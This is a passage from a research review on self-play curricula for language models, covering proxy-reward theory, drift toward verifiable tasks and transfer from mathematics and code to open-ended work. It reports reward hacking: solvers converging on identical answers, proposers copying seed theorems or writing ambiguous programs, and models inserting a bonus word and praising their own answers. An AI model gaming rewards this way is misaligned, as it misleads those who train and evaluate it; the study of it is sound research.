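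Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that gains on a suitable proxy are real gains if the system must hold the omitted attributes constant. A quota for open-ended tasks meets this condition only partly, because it fixes how much the model practices those tasks but not how good it becomes at them. They also showed that people can do better by revising the proxy at intervals, if the system changes slowly enough between revisions and does not waste resources. A designer could do something similar by inspecting the task mix between training rounds and adjusting the filter.

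Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, applied similar reasoning to society. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. But trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Christiano argues that easily measured goals are already easier to pursue, and that machine learning will widen the gap by trying a huge number of strategies. He expects people to notice bad measures and improve them until the systems become too complex for human reasoning.

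In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and largely reverse the damage. The disagreement is over whether people can keep correcting the measures. The same question applies to curricula. Designers can change a filter or quota when they see the task mix shifting, but only if they record the mix and can tell whether the open-ended tasks are any good.

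### Is verifier's law a law?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei lists five conditions for verifiability: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the check can rank many solutions to the same problem instead of just passing or failing them. Wei argues that a neural network can take many training steps on tasks that meet these conditions and learn a lot from each step. He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five.

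His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he points out that a benchmark that fails any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much verifiability contributed. The claim is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved task is impossible or needs more time. "Verifier's law" is better understood as a generalisation with a plausible mechanism than as a law.

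The law also does not predict which way a curriculum will drift, because it concerns how easily a model learns a task, while drift depends on how much reward the proposer gets for the task. A reward model can score responses quickly, score many at once and rank them, so it meets three of the five conditions even for essays. But its scores may not track quality closely, so a loop that relied on it could reward the proposer highly for open-ended tasks while the solver learned little of value.

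Wei notes that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance. In the two-family model, this would raise B's acceptance rate and slow the drift toward A.

### How people search when one option is lit

In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) tested whether people search too narrowly when they already know of one fairly good option. They had 180 people play an online game in groups of five. Each group faced five mountains, and each mountain hid one gem: a low-value topaz with 60% probability, a medium-value ruby with 20% or a high-value diamond with 20%. Players took turns choosing a mountain, saw what the group had found, and then chose again. Players who picked the same mountain each received the full value of its gem. In some rounds, the researchers revealed one gem before the first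 choice.

Compared with revealing nothing, revealing a ruby reduced the share of hidden mountains that groups explored by 38.6 percentage points and their total earnings by about 5%. In rounds with at least one diamond, it reduced the chance of finding one by 56%. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect, and revealing a diamond raised earnings.

The players may have been acting rationally. In one of the paper's examples, the gems are worth 0, 6 and 15, with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. An unexplored mountain is worth 3.6 on average, so a player who passes up a known ruby loses 2.4 in the first period. The chance of finding a diamond for the second period is worth only 0.2 × (15 − 6) = 1.8, so the player does better by taking the ruby twice, which earns 12. With no ruby revealed, the five players would explore all five mountains and then share the best discovery, earning about 14.6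 each on average. They earn less when the ruby is revealed because each player ignores the value of exploration to the other four.

Competition weakened the effect. When a mountain paid nothing after three players had chosen it, revealing a ruby no longer lowered earnings, though groups still explored less. When only one player could profit from each mountain, revealing a gem made no significant difference. R-Zero similarly lowers the reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

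Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene by 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than if they had found only weak candidates. For example, early evidence on Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, pointed to the gene APOA1 in 1982, and researchers did not identify the true cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Moderately promising finds could have been more common in diseases that were harder to explain. The result held when Hoelzemann and colleagues addressed this using the fact that genes shared with mice are cheaper to study, which affects what scientists find early for reasons unrelated to the disease.

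Moderate, dependable rewards can similarly discourage a proposer from searching for something better. A proposer that already earns 0.45 from code tasks has little immediate incentive to try open-ended tasks, even if some of them would eventually yield higher rewards. In the study, though, the narrowing came from what the players already knew, not from differences in verifiability, since they could check every gem equally well once someone had explored its mountain.

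### What the theory assumes about transfer

The two-family model tracks which tasks the proposer writes, but not what the solver learns from them. Estimating the harm from drift also requires a transfer rate, τ. Suppose practising one B task improves open-ended work by 1 unit, and practising one A task improves it by τ units. At the start, when 25% of the training data is B, the average improvement per task is 0.25 + 0.75τ. After ten rounds, when about 2% is B, the average improvement is about 0.02 + 0.98τ.

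Drift slows improvement in open-ended work by more than 90% if τ is 0, by about a fifth if τ is 0.5, and not at all if τ is 1.

The established theories include assumptions about the same quantity. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, positive transfer would make C₁₂ smaller or negative, which strengthens the case for rewarding measured work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that, once resources are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. Positive transfer would break that assumption, because the same hour of training could improve both code and judgment. Their theorem on unlimited loss fits best if τ is negative, meaning each additional code task worsens the model's judgment.

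## What training runs show about the task mix

Under the two-family model, open-ended tasks should make up a shrinking share of what a proposer writes. Most published measurements instead cover how much a proposer repeats itself within one domain. Only movement between domains counts as drift, as when a proposer starts with half algebra and half essay topics and ends with only algebra. Narrowing within a domain, such as going from algebra, geometry and probability to only algebra, is still relevant because it shows whether training can change what a proposer writes in ways its designers did not intend.

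### Repetition in R-Zero's mathematics questions

R-Zero's proposer loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that this penalty kept shrinking while the proposer's questions became more repetitive. The penalty compares only the wording of questions within one batch, so the proposer could avoid it by returning to questions from earlier rounds, or by turning a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits into one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles. The two puzzles share few words but need the same pair of equations.

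To detect this kind of repetition, Li and colleagues had a coding model turn each question into a short Python program that solves it, with neutral variable names in place of words such as "apples". Another model converted each program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs received similar lists. The researchers measured repetition within a round as the average similarity between pairs of that round's questions. To measure repetition across rounds, they compared each new question with a store of earlier ones and averaged two values, its similarity to the closest match and its mean similarity to the whole store.

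Both measures rose over five rounds of R-Zero. GPT-4o also compared new questions with their three closest predecessors, and the share it labeled duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. GPT-4o was instructed to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same technique, and to lean toward "duplicate" when in doubt, so the level means little. The increase is more informative because the instructions stayed the same.

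R-Zero's benchmark scores fell over the later rounds. A 4-billion-parameter model started with an average of 42.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks, reached 49.1 after three rounds and dropped to 42.9 after five. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.2 to 54.7, then fell to 53.1. R-Diverse, which Li and colleagues built in response, penalises questions that resemble those from earlier rounds as well as the current one. It measures similarity by comparing programs instead of wording, and mixes old questions into the solver's training. With R-Diverse, the smaller model improved in every round and reached 52.59 after five. It reached only 49.62 without the memory of earlier rounds, and 50.50 without the comparison of programs.

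Repetition is probably not the only cause of R-Zero's decline. R-Zero takes its reference answers from majority votes, and Huang and colleagues found that these became less accurate in later rounds. Yu and colleagues tested another self-training method on two mathematics models, which gained 3.2 and 5.3 points over three rounds and then improved little or got worse. They suggest that errors in the models' own labels had accumulated. But R-Diverse also takes its answers from majority votes and kept improving, so wrong answers are unlikely to explain all of R-Zero's decline.

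R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's proposer prompt, so neither system could move beyond mathematics. Its measure of repetition would also be hard to apply to a mixed curriculum, because some questions, such as essay questions, can't be solved by a program. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not work in domains that are difficult to formalise.

### Which facts a proposer uses from a medical report

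SPICE, which generates questions from documents, fixes how often each document appears but lets the proposer decide what to ask about it. *CasePlay* (2026) examined those decisions using 4,281 medical case reports, which follow patients from their first symptoms to treatment. A language model listed an average of 48 facts in each report and identified which ones each question used. The researchers tracked the share of facts that had appeared in at least one question so far.

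With SPICE, this share levelled off at 0.33, or about 16 facts per report, and later questions mostly reused the same facts. Before training, the paper's own method extracts up to four "knowledge points" from each report, such as how a patient's symptoms responded to a drug. The proposer then writes questions about each point in turn. The share reached 0.42 over 15 rounds, each with ten updates to the proposer and ten to the solver.

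The plateau shows that SPICE's proposer had a narrow focus, but not that its focus narrowed over time. A cumulative share cannot fall, and it would level off even if the proposer's preferences never changed, because the unused facts would increasingly be ones it rarely chose. The paper's count of question types doesn't show narrowing either. When the researchers removed the knowledge points from their own method, 64.5% of questions were about diagnosis, and the rest were about treatments, mechanisms, findings and explanations. That figure covers the whole run, so the proposer may have favoured diagnosis from the beginning.

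The preference for diagnosis doesn't seem to come from diagnosis questions having one clear answer. Every question in the run was multiple choice with an answer key, so a program could mark a question about treatment just as easily. *CasePlay* attributes the imbalance to how prominent the final diagnosis is in a case report. Restoring the knowledge points made the question types more balanced and raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 64.9 to 66.2.

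The learnability reward did not ensure good questions either, since a proposer can satisfy it with shallow questions even when it has a detailed report to draw on. The researchers took questions that the solver answered correctly half the time, which earn the highest learnability reward, and had another model grade them on how many clues they required, how much reasoning they needed and how plausible the wrong options were. The grader gave 31.3% of SPICE's questions a score of 0.6 or less out of 1. Training on a random selection of these half-solved questions raised average accuracy from 63.1 to 63.5, while training on those that scored above 0.6 raised it to 64.3.

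### Falling entropy and copied theorems

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, used Absolute Zero to train two coding models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They tracked entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text before it. Entropy fell in both models during training, though it stayed higher when they were proposing puzzles than when they were solving them.

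In another run with the smaller model, the researchers froze the proposer role, so that only attempts at solving puzzles updated the weights. Entropy stayed higher than in the standard run. Chae and colleagues suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the model. If so, the extra loss of entropy may come from the amount of training rather than a preference for particular tasks. A run that froze the proposer but gave the solver twice as many updates would help separate these explanations.

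Entropy is also a poor substitute for a count of tasks. A proposer's entropy could fall because it predicts Python's syntax more confidently, even if its programs cover as many subjects as before. Its entropy could also stay high if it only varied the names in one familiar program. When the researchers tested 800 output-prediction puzzles from different stages of training, success rates were lower on the later puzzles, so the fall in entropy did not reflect a move to easier ones.

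*CompassPlay* (2026) provides more direct evidence that rewards can narrow the tasks a proposer writes. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved (the seed) and wrote a related conjecture for the solver to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. One version rewarded conjectures that the solver proved only some of the time, and rewarded harder ones more. Another rewarded a conjecture if learning its proof would change the solver's weights in nearly the same direction as learning the seed's proof. The easiest way to earn the second reward was to copy the seed.

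The researchers counted a conjecture as a copy if it and the seed shared more than 80% of the tokens that appeared in either. With the second reward, copies made up 96% of the eligible conjectures by the 75th iteration. With the difficulty reward, they fell below 1% by the 40th. Multiplying the second reward by a factor for novelty suppressed the copying. Each version ran only once, but the gap between the two rewards is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation between runs. Lean checked the proofs in every version, so differences in verifiability cannot explain the gap.

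### Outside material and the balance of topics

The range of tasks a proposer writes also depends on what its prompt contains. Yu and colleagues tested this without any training by asking models to generate 1,000 queries under each of several conditions. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively distinct kinds of query a set contains. Without examples in the prompt, the two highest scores were 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5. When the prompts drew on a whole dataset of 175 instructions, the score rose to 29.1.

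The dataset itself scored only 20.0, so the generated queries were more varied than the examples they were based on, although part of the difference may come from comparing 1,000 queries with 175. By contrast, expanding on a few examples, or repeatedly rewriting one, produced variety closer to that of the original dataset. These scores measure the variety of tasks available for training, not how training changes it.

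The clearest evidence against narrowing comes from *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to answer questions using a search engine. The proposer receives an answer, searches for facts that lead to it, and writes a question. Given "Castle Drogo", for example, it asked for the castle in Devon whose architect also helped create the garden at Hestercombe House. A question enters training only if the solver can answer it from the documents the proposer found, with some unrelated documents mixed in.

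Lu and colleagues sorted the questions into topics using a statistical method that groups texts by the words they contain. The mix of topics stayed balanced throughout the 150 to 200 steps of training. Over the same period, the share of the proposer's questions that passed the filter rose from almost none to about half, and another model rated the later questions as harder. A proposer can therefore adapt to a filter and a difficulty reward without abandoning any of its topics.

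But the researchers, not the proposer, chose the answers, drawing them at random from a fixed list of 50,000. The list was 26.3% people, 12.9% times and dates, 9.2% places and 8.4% music, with many smaller groups. A question whose answer is a castle will usually be about buildings or places, so the list probably accounts for much of the balance. It in effect set a quota, and the two-family model also predicts that a quota would prevent drift. Since every question had a known answer, the result does not show what would happen to tasks without known answers.

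Another experiment by Lu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the two-family model. When they gave questions that failed the filter a reward of −0.1 instead of the usual 0, the share of valid questions collapsed toward zero. They explain that the penalty pushed the proposer away from its current behaviour, which made its output more random and even less likely to pass. In the two-family model, penalising rejected tasks would only speed up the move toward accepted ones. That model assumes a proposer shifts smoothly toward whatever earns more, but a real training run may break down instead.

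### Whether the filter or the reward keeps training stable

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the validity filter and the rewards separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for up to 700 steps on puzzles like those in Absolute Zero, in which the solver predicts a program's output. The filter admitted a puzzle to training only if its program ran and gave the same output twice; without the filter, any proposal in a readable format could enter. The solver's reward depended on either whether its answer matched Python's output or what share of its 16 answers agreed. They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number answer.

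| Validity filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy on Python puzzles | Accuracy in the toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Match with the true output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement among answers | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | Match with the true output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement among answers | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

The filter kept the runs stable with either reward. Without it, runs on the Python puzzles collapsed whichever reward was used. When the reward was agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer in all 16 attempts, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum and its accuracy was close to zero.

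Rewarding the true output failed for a different reason. The proposer began to write programs whose output depended on details such as the arbitrary order in which Python stores some collections, and these programs filled the training pool. In the toy language, which cannot express such programs, the solver's accuracy stayed near its starting level even without a filter. A filter is therefore necessary when some tasks lack a definite answer, but a language that rules out such tasks can partly replace it.

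In the Python runs without a filter, the curriculum moved away from tasks that a program could check reliably. This is the opposite of the drift that critics of self-generated curricula expect, but it fits the two-family model. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, so programs with unpredictable outputs earned high rewards. However, the shift occurred entirely within Python, and ambiguous programs are faulty tasks rather than open-ended ones.

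Pu and colleagues also tested the agreement reward with filters that let in some faulty programs. Accuracy on the Python puzzles was 0.674 with a strict filter, 0.651 when the filter admitted 20% of the programs it should have rejected, and 0.004 when it admitted 40%. Designers therefore have a practical reason to keep filters strict, and a filter that requires one repeatable output excludes every open-ended task. The experiment does not show that open-ended tasks would cause a similar collapse if a competent judge graded them. Kuba and colleagues, for example, kept Language Self-Play from degenerating by adding a second quality score.

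The supply of new puzzles dwindled even under strict filtering. In a run with the filter on and true outputs as the reference, the solver learned quickly for 160 steps, improved more slowly until about step 440 by practising on stored puzzles, and then stagnated. In another run with a strict filter, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool in the late stages. Pu and colleagues blame the proposer's limited ability to invent new puzzles of suitable difficulty. Loosening the filter to admit 5% of faulty programs after step 150 did not help, as accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict filter.

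In the two-family model, a shortage of rewarding verifiable tasks is one reason a proposer might return to open-ended ones. These runs suggest this shortage can develop within a few hundred steps, at least for a small model. The proposer in these runs could not switch to open-ended tasks because its prompt asked only for Python programs.

### An experiment with a free choice

These proposers could not choose between verifiable and open-ended tasks because their prompts asked for mathematics, Python programs, theorems, multiple-choice questions or questions with a known answer. Language Self-Play did let its proposer choose, but it had no filter or verifier, so requests with checkable answers had no built-in advantage. The drift claim therefore still lacks a direct test.

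Such a test would use one prompt that asks for any task a language model would benefit from practising, so that both kinds of task compete under GRPO. With each task, the proposer would supply either a way to check the answer, such as a set of tests, or a rubric for a judge model. Researchers could first train the proposer on a balanced set of examples so that it starts out proposing both kinds about equally often.

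In every round, researchers would sample 1,000 proposals before filtering and 1,000 after it, to separate the filter's effect from changes in the proposer. People who did not know which round a task came from would sort the samples by content, not by the proposer's labels, since the proposer might attach a rubric to an arithmetic problem. With 1,000 proposals, the margin of error around an even split is about 3 percentage points. The two-family model, whose numbers are invented, predicts a rise from 50% to 57% verifiable in the first round, which would be large enough to detect. The experiment should run for at least ten rounds, since R-Zero's decline appeared only after the third. Researchers should also repeat it several times to measure the variation between runs.

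Comparison runs would help to identify the cause of any shift:

- **Shuffled rewards.** The researchers would reassign the proposer's rewards at random among its tasks. Any consistent shift that remained would have to come from something else, such as the solver's training if both roles share weights.
- **Equal treatment.** The filter would accept both kinds of task at the same rate, and the researchers would rescale the rewards so that both earned the same on average. If the shift disappeared, differences in acceptance and reward would be the likely cause.
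- **A lenient judge.** The judge would accept most open-ended tasks and score the responses generously. The two-family model predicts that the mix would then move toward open-ended tasks.

If the share of open-ended proposals held steady in the main run even though the filter accepted fewer of them, the drift claim would be wrong for that system. The researchers would also need to check whether the open-ended tasks themselves had changed. They could calculate a Vendi score for each kind of task and count the rubrics made up of items that a program could check, such as a word limit or a required heading. Otherwise, half the curriculum could still be labeled open-ended even if its tasks had turned into formatting exercises.

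## Experiments on transfer from verifiable to open-ended tasks

The harm from drift depends on the transfer rate τ, which researchers can estimate by training a model on verifiable tasks and testing it on open-ended ones. Most of these experiments use human-written problems instead of a self-generated curriculum, but they train the solver in much the same way, by rewarding answers that a verifier accepts.

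### Mathematics and chat under one recipe

A model trained on mathematics usually differs from one trained on chat in both its prompts and its rewards, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the rewards separately in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts each with the same algorithm and settings. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly on science and engineering) or chat messages, such as a teacher's request for help with a science project. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model.

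MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. AlpacaEval has 805 open-ended requests, and Arena-Hard has 500. For both sets of requests, a judge model compared each response with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won. The AlpacaEval score also adjusts for length, because judges tend to prefer longer responses.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
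|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Verifier for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
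| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, about 45% of the 56.9 points gained by training directly on chat. On Arena-Hard, it raised the score by 37.7 points, about 71% of the 52.9 gained by training on chat. If these benchmarks measured open-ended ability perfectly, τ would be between 0.45 and 0.71 for this model.

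The estimate depends on when training stops. The mathematics-trained model scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval after five passes through its prompts, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after fifteen. The chat-trained model scored 42.4, 45.1 and 61.2 at the same points, so the share fell from about 62% after ten passes to 45% after fifteen. More verifiable data doesn't seem to help. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. The two-family model assumes that τ is constant, but these results suggest that it starts high and falls during training. A self-play loop that runs for hundreds of steps might therefore do most of its training after τ has fallen.

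With mathematics problems as training prompts, replacing the verifier with a reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. With web questions, the same change added 12.7 and 7.8 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward matters for open-ended quality mainly when a prompt leaves room for responses to differ in more than their final answer. Switching to a reward model in a curriculum of competition problems would therefore improve open-ended work little unless the designer also changed the tasks.

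Transfer also ran from chat to mathematics, and it was stronger in that direction. Chat training raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for mathematics training, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. On the harder problems of the AIME, an American school competition, chat training added 4.0 points, compared with 6.6 for mathematics training. The reward model may favour correct reasoning even without a reference answer. Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning of either kind brings out mathematical ability that the base model already had. A run with only 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, which fits the second explanation.

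The pattern held in an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, where mathematics training produced 43% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and 59% on Arena-Hard. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also scored the chat-trained model higher than the mathematics-trained one, although its scores were lower for every model and the gaps were smaller. On AlpacaEval, it gave the mathematics-trained 4-billion-parameter model 8.9 and the chat-trained one 21.9, compared with 29.9 and 61.2 from the first judge.

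### Mixing the two kinds of task

Replacing half of the mathematics problems with chat requests, and scoring everything with the reward model, raised AlpacaEval from 34.3 to 54.0 and left MATH500 almost unchanged. When a verifier scored the mathematics half instead, MATH500 was 2.4 points higher and AlpacaEval 7.5 points lower. Two runs of the same mixture with different random seeds differed by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 1.5 points on AlpacaEval, so the MATH500 difference could easily be noise, but the AlpacaEval difference is less likely to be.

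A drifting curriculum would move the model from open-ended practice to verifiable practice. Yin and colleagues tested something similar by training on chat first and then on tasks with a verifier. When the second stage used mathematics, AlpacaEval fell from 61.2 to 52.2, but Arena-Hard rose slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2. When it used the more varied web questions, AlpacaEval was 60.4 and Arena-Hard was 78.7. Later verifiable training therefore didn't erase what the model had learned from chat, although training only on mathematics in that stage may have done some harm. They ran each sequence only once.

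The model trained on mathematics and then on chat had the best mathematics score, 83.2 on MATH500. It scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval. The two-stage models had twice as much training as the others, which may explain part of their advantage in mathematics.

### Starting from a model that can already chat

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found no transfer from mathematics to chat. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate about 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash so that it could hold a conversation. They then trained copies with reinforcement learning for 120 steps on mathematics, chat or an equal mix. In the version that wrote out its reasoning before answering, mathematics training raised the MATH500 score from 18.8 to 24.7 but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 29.7 to 28.5. Chat training raised the AlpacaEval score to 52.3.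 On WildBench, a test of real user requests scored from −100 to 100, the model's score fell from −1.6 to −1.8 with mathematics training and rose to 38.1 with chat training.

The choice of starting model probably explains much of the disagreement with the Qwen3 results. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, and found little transfer.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval before | After mathematics | After chat | Mathematics gain as a share of chat gain |
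|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after imitation | 29.7 | 28.5 | 52.3 | −5% |

On Arena-Hard, the share for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was only 6%.

Base models often fail to finish their answers. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. A judge will prefer a complete answer to one that never ends, so a model can gain many points on a chat benchmark by learning to stop. A model that already finishes its answers has less to gain this way. The transfer that remains in such models is more relevant to judgment, and it looks small.

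Bhaskar and colleagues also tested SimpleRL-Zoo, which another group had made by training the Qwen2.5-7B base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The base model scored 4.5 on AlpacaEval and SimpleRL-Zoo scored 35.4. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained the same base model on chat, it scored 54.0. By this rough comparison, training on mathematics produced about 62% of the gain from training on chat, so their own tests show substantial transfer when training starts from a base model.

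But all the base models in these comparisons are from the Qwen family, and both instruction-following models are from the Llama family. The difference could therefore come from how the two families were pretrained. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train a Llama base model and an instruction-following Qwen model on mathematics under the same recipe.

Step-by-step reasoning can help with open-ended tasks despite the lack of transfer. Bhaskar and colleagues trained pairs of models on chat that differed only in whether they reasoned before answering. In the pair trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that reasoned scored 58.7 on AlpacaEval and the other scored 45.6. The reasoning model began by listing the constraints in a request and often went back to revise earlier parts of its plan. Telling the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to reason first, without training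 it to do so, cut its score from 42.0 to 21.8. A model seems to need training in how to reason about open-ended tasks, which mathematics alone doesn't provide.

A modest amount of chat practice may be enough. The model trained on the equal mix alternated between batches of mathematics and chat, so it had about half as much chat practice as the model trained on chat alone. It kept most of the gain in mathematics, scoring 24.0 on MATH500, and reached 33.2 on WildBench and 39.0 on AlpacaEval. Its gain was about 88% of the chat-only model's gain on WildBench, but only 41% on AlpacaEval.

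### Imitating solutions and finding them

Models can also learn mathematics by imitating worked solutions. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this with reinforcement learning by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions written by a larger model, while another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

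The average mathematics score rose from 27.7 to 49.8 with imitation and to 53.8 with reinforcement learning. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation and following formatting instructions, the average fell from 45.7 to 21.1 with imitation but rose to 53.2 with reinforcement learning.

To find out why, Huan and colleagues looked for tokens that each trained model chose but the base model would have ranked lower. One task was to write an email telling a boss that the user was quitting. Reinforcement learning had shifted 14 tokens, including "formally", while imitation had shifted 158, including many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The imitation-trained model had learned to second-guess itself from mathematics solutions and did the same when writing the email, where it didn't help. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that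 the model already produces, which may be why it changes unrelated behaviour less.

Self-generated curricula normally use reinforcement learning, so they should avoid most of this damage. The positive transfer is weaker evidence, however. Huan and colleagues measured it with a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

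TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The index for the four tests that need little reasoning was 29.3 after reinforcement learning. Most of that came from CoQA, the conversational test, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. The base model may have scored so low on CoQA because it didn't answer in the expected form, as happened with the Qwen3 models on chat benchmarks. None of the four tests is open-ended in the sense used here, because they all have reference answers or fixed rules.

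Imitation also complicates comparisons among published models. Bhaskar and colleagues found that four models known for mathematics did poorly on chat, but at least two of them had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. One of these had the lowest WildBench score of the four, −29.8, which may reflect how it learned mathematics more than any general limit on transfer.

### From code to mathematics, law and medicine

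Training on self-generated code puzzles can produce large gains in mathematics. The 10.9-point gain reported earlier for *Absolute Zero* came from a general 7-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues found gains of 15.2 points for a code-specialised model of the same size and 22.8 points for a 14-billion-parameter version. Models that other groups trained on human-written code problems improved in mathematics by an average of only 0.65 points.

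Part of this gain probably comes from ability the model already had. The code model rose from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a related model trained to follow instructions, already scored 37.0 without self-play. The gain was also much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, which rose 3.4 points.

When Zhao and colleagues trained the general 7-billion-parameter model only to predict the outputs of programs, it averaged 32.0 in mathematics, compared with 38.4 when they trained it on all three kinds of puzzle. A curriculum that narrowed toward one kind of code task could therefore transfer less well, even if it had never contained an open-ended task.

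*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares six verifiable domains in a dataset called Guru. Cheng and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but they improved at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program does (the kind of task in *Absolute Zero*) mainly after training on the same domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three are common in pretraining text, so almost any reinforcement learning can bring out the relevant skills, while less familiar skills have to be learned directly. If the same is true of open-ended work, transfer should be better for common kinds of writing than for unusual research judgments.

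Harder problems can also reduce transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The model trained mainly on hard problems scored higher on AIME (21.7 versus 15.8) but lower on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks (73.1 versus 82.3). Its scores on harder tests in other domains were similar or better. Self-play systems typically make their tasks harder as the solver improves, so they could face the same trade-off.

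*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with their starting versions on 16 benchmarks. These included knowledge-based questions in law, finance and medicine, which depend more on interpretation than mathematics and code do. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 points on the knowledge-based questions. In a controlled experiment, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 mathematics problems improved its performance on code but lowered its accuracy on the knowledge-based questions.

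Hu and colleagues also trained a copy on 40,000 questions from other subjects, and its accuracy on the legal, financial and medical tests fell too, so the results don't establish that skill in mathematics is no help with legal judgment. The tests may depend on facts that a small model doesn't know and that reinforcement learning can't supply. They also have answer keys, so they measure judgment only on questions with settled answers.

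Three of the 18 models came from *Absolute Zero*, and their results outside code were erratic. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.6 points, the 7-billion one lost 23.3 and the 14-billion one gained 24.3. *Absolute Zero* reported gains in mathematics for all three. Swings this large may depend more on whether a model formats its answers as the test requires than on what it learned from code.

### What chat benchmarks can measure

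These experiments provide the best available estimates of τ, but their open-ended tests consist mainly of everyday requests, and language models score the answers. A judge model can distinguish a helpful answer from a rambling one, but it is much less clear that it can distinguish a promising research plan from one that only sounds promising. Chat benchmarks therefore cover the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues consider easy to supervise, and provide little evidence about the hard-to-supervise ones, on which human judgment is itself systematically flawed.

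A more flattering style can also raise a model's score. To test how quickly a model would exploit a faulty reward, Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus for any response that contained the word "absolutely". After 100 training steps, at least 95% of responses contained it. Even without the bonus, chat training made the model that reasoned before answering more likely to praise its own answer, for example by calling it comprehensive. The share of responses with such praise rose by 22 percentage points.

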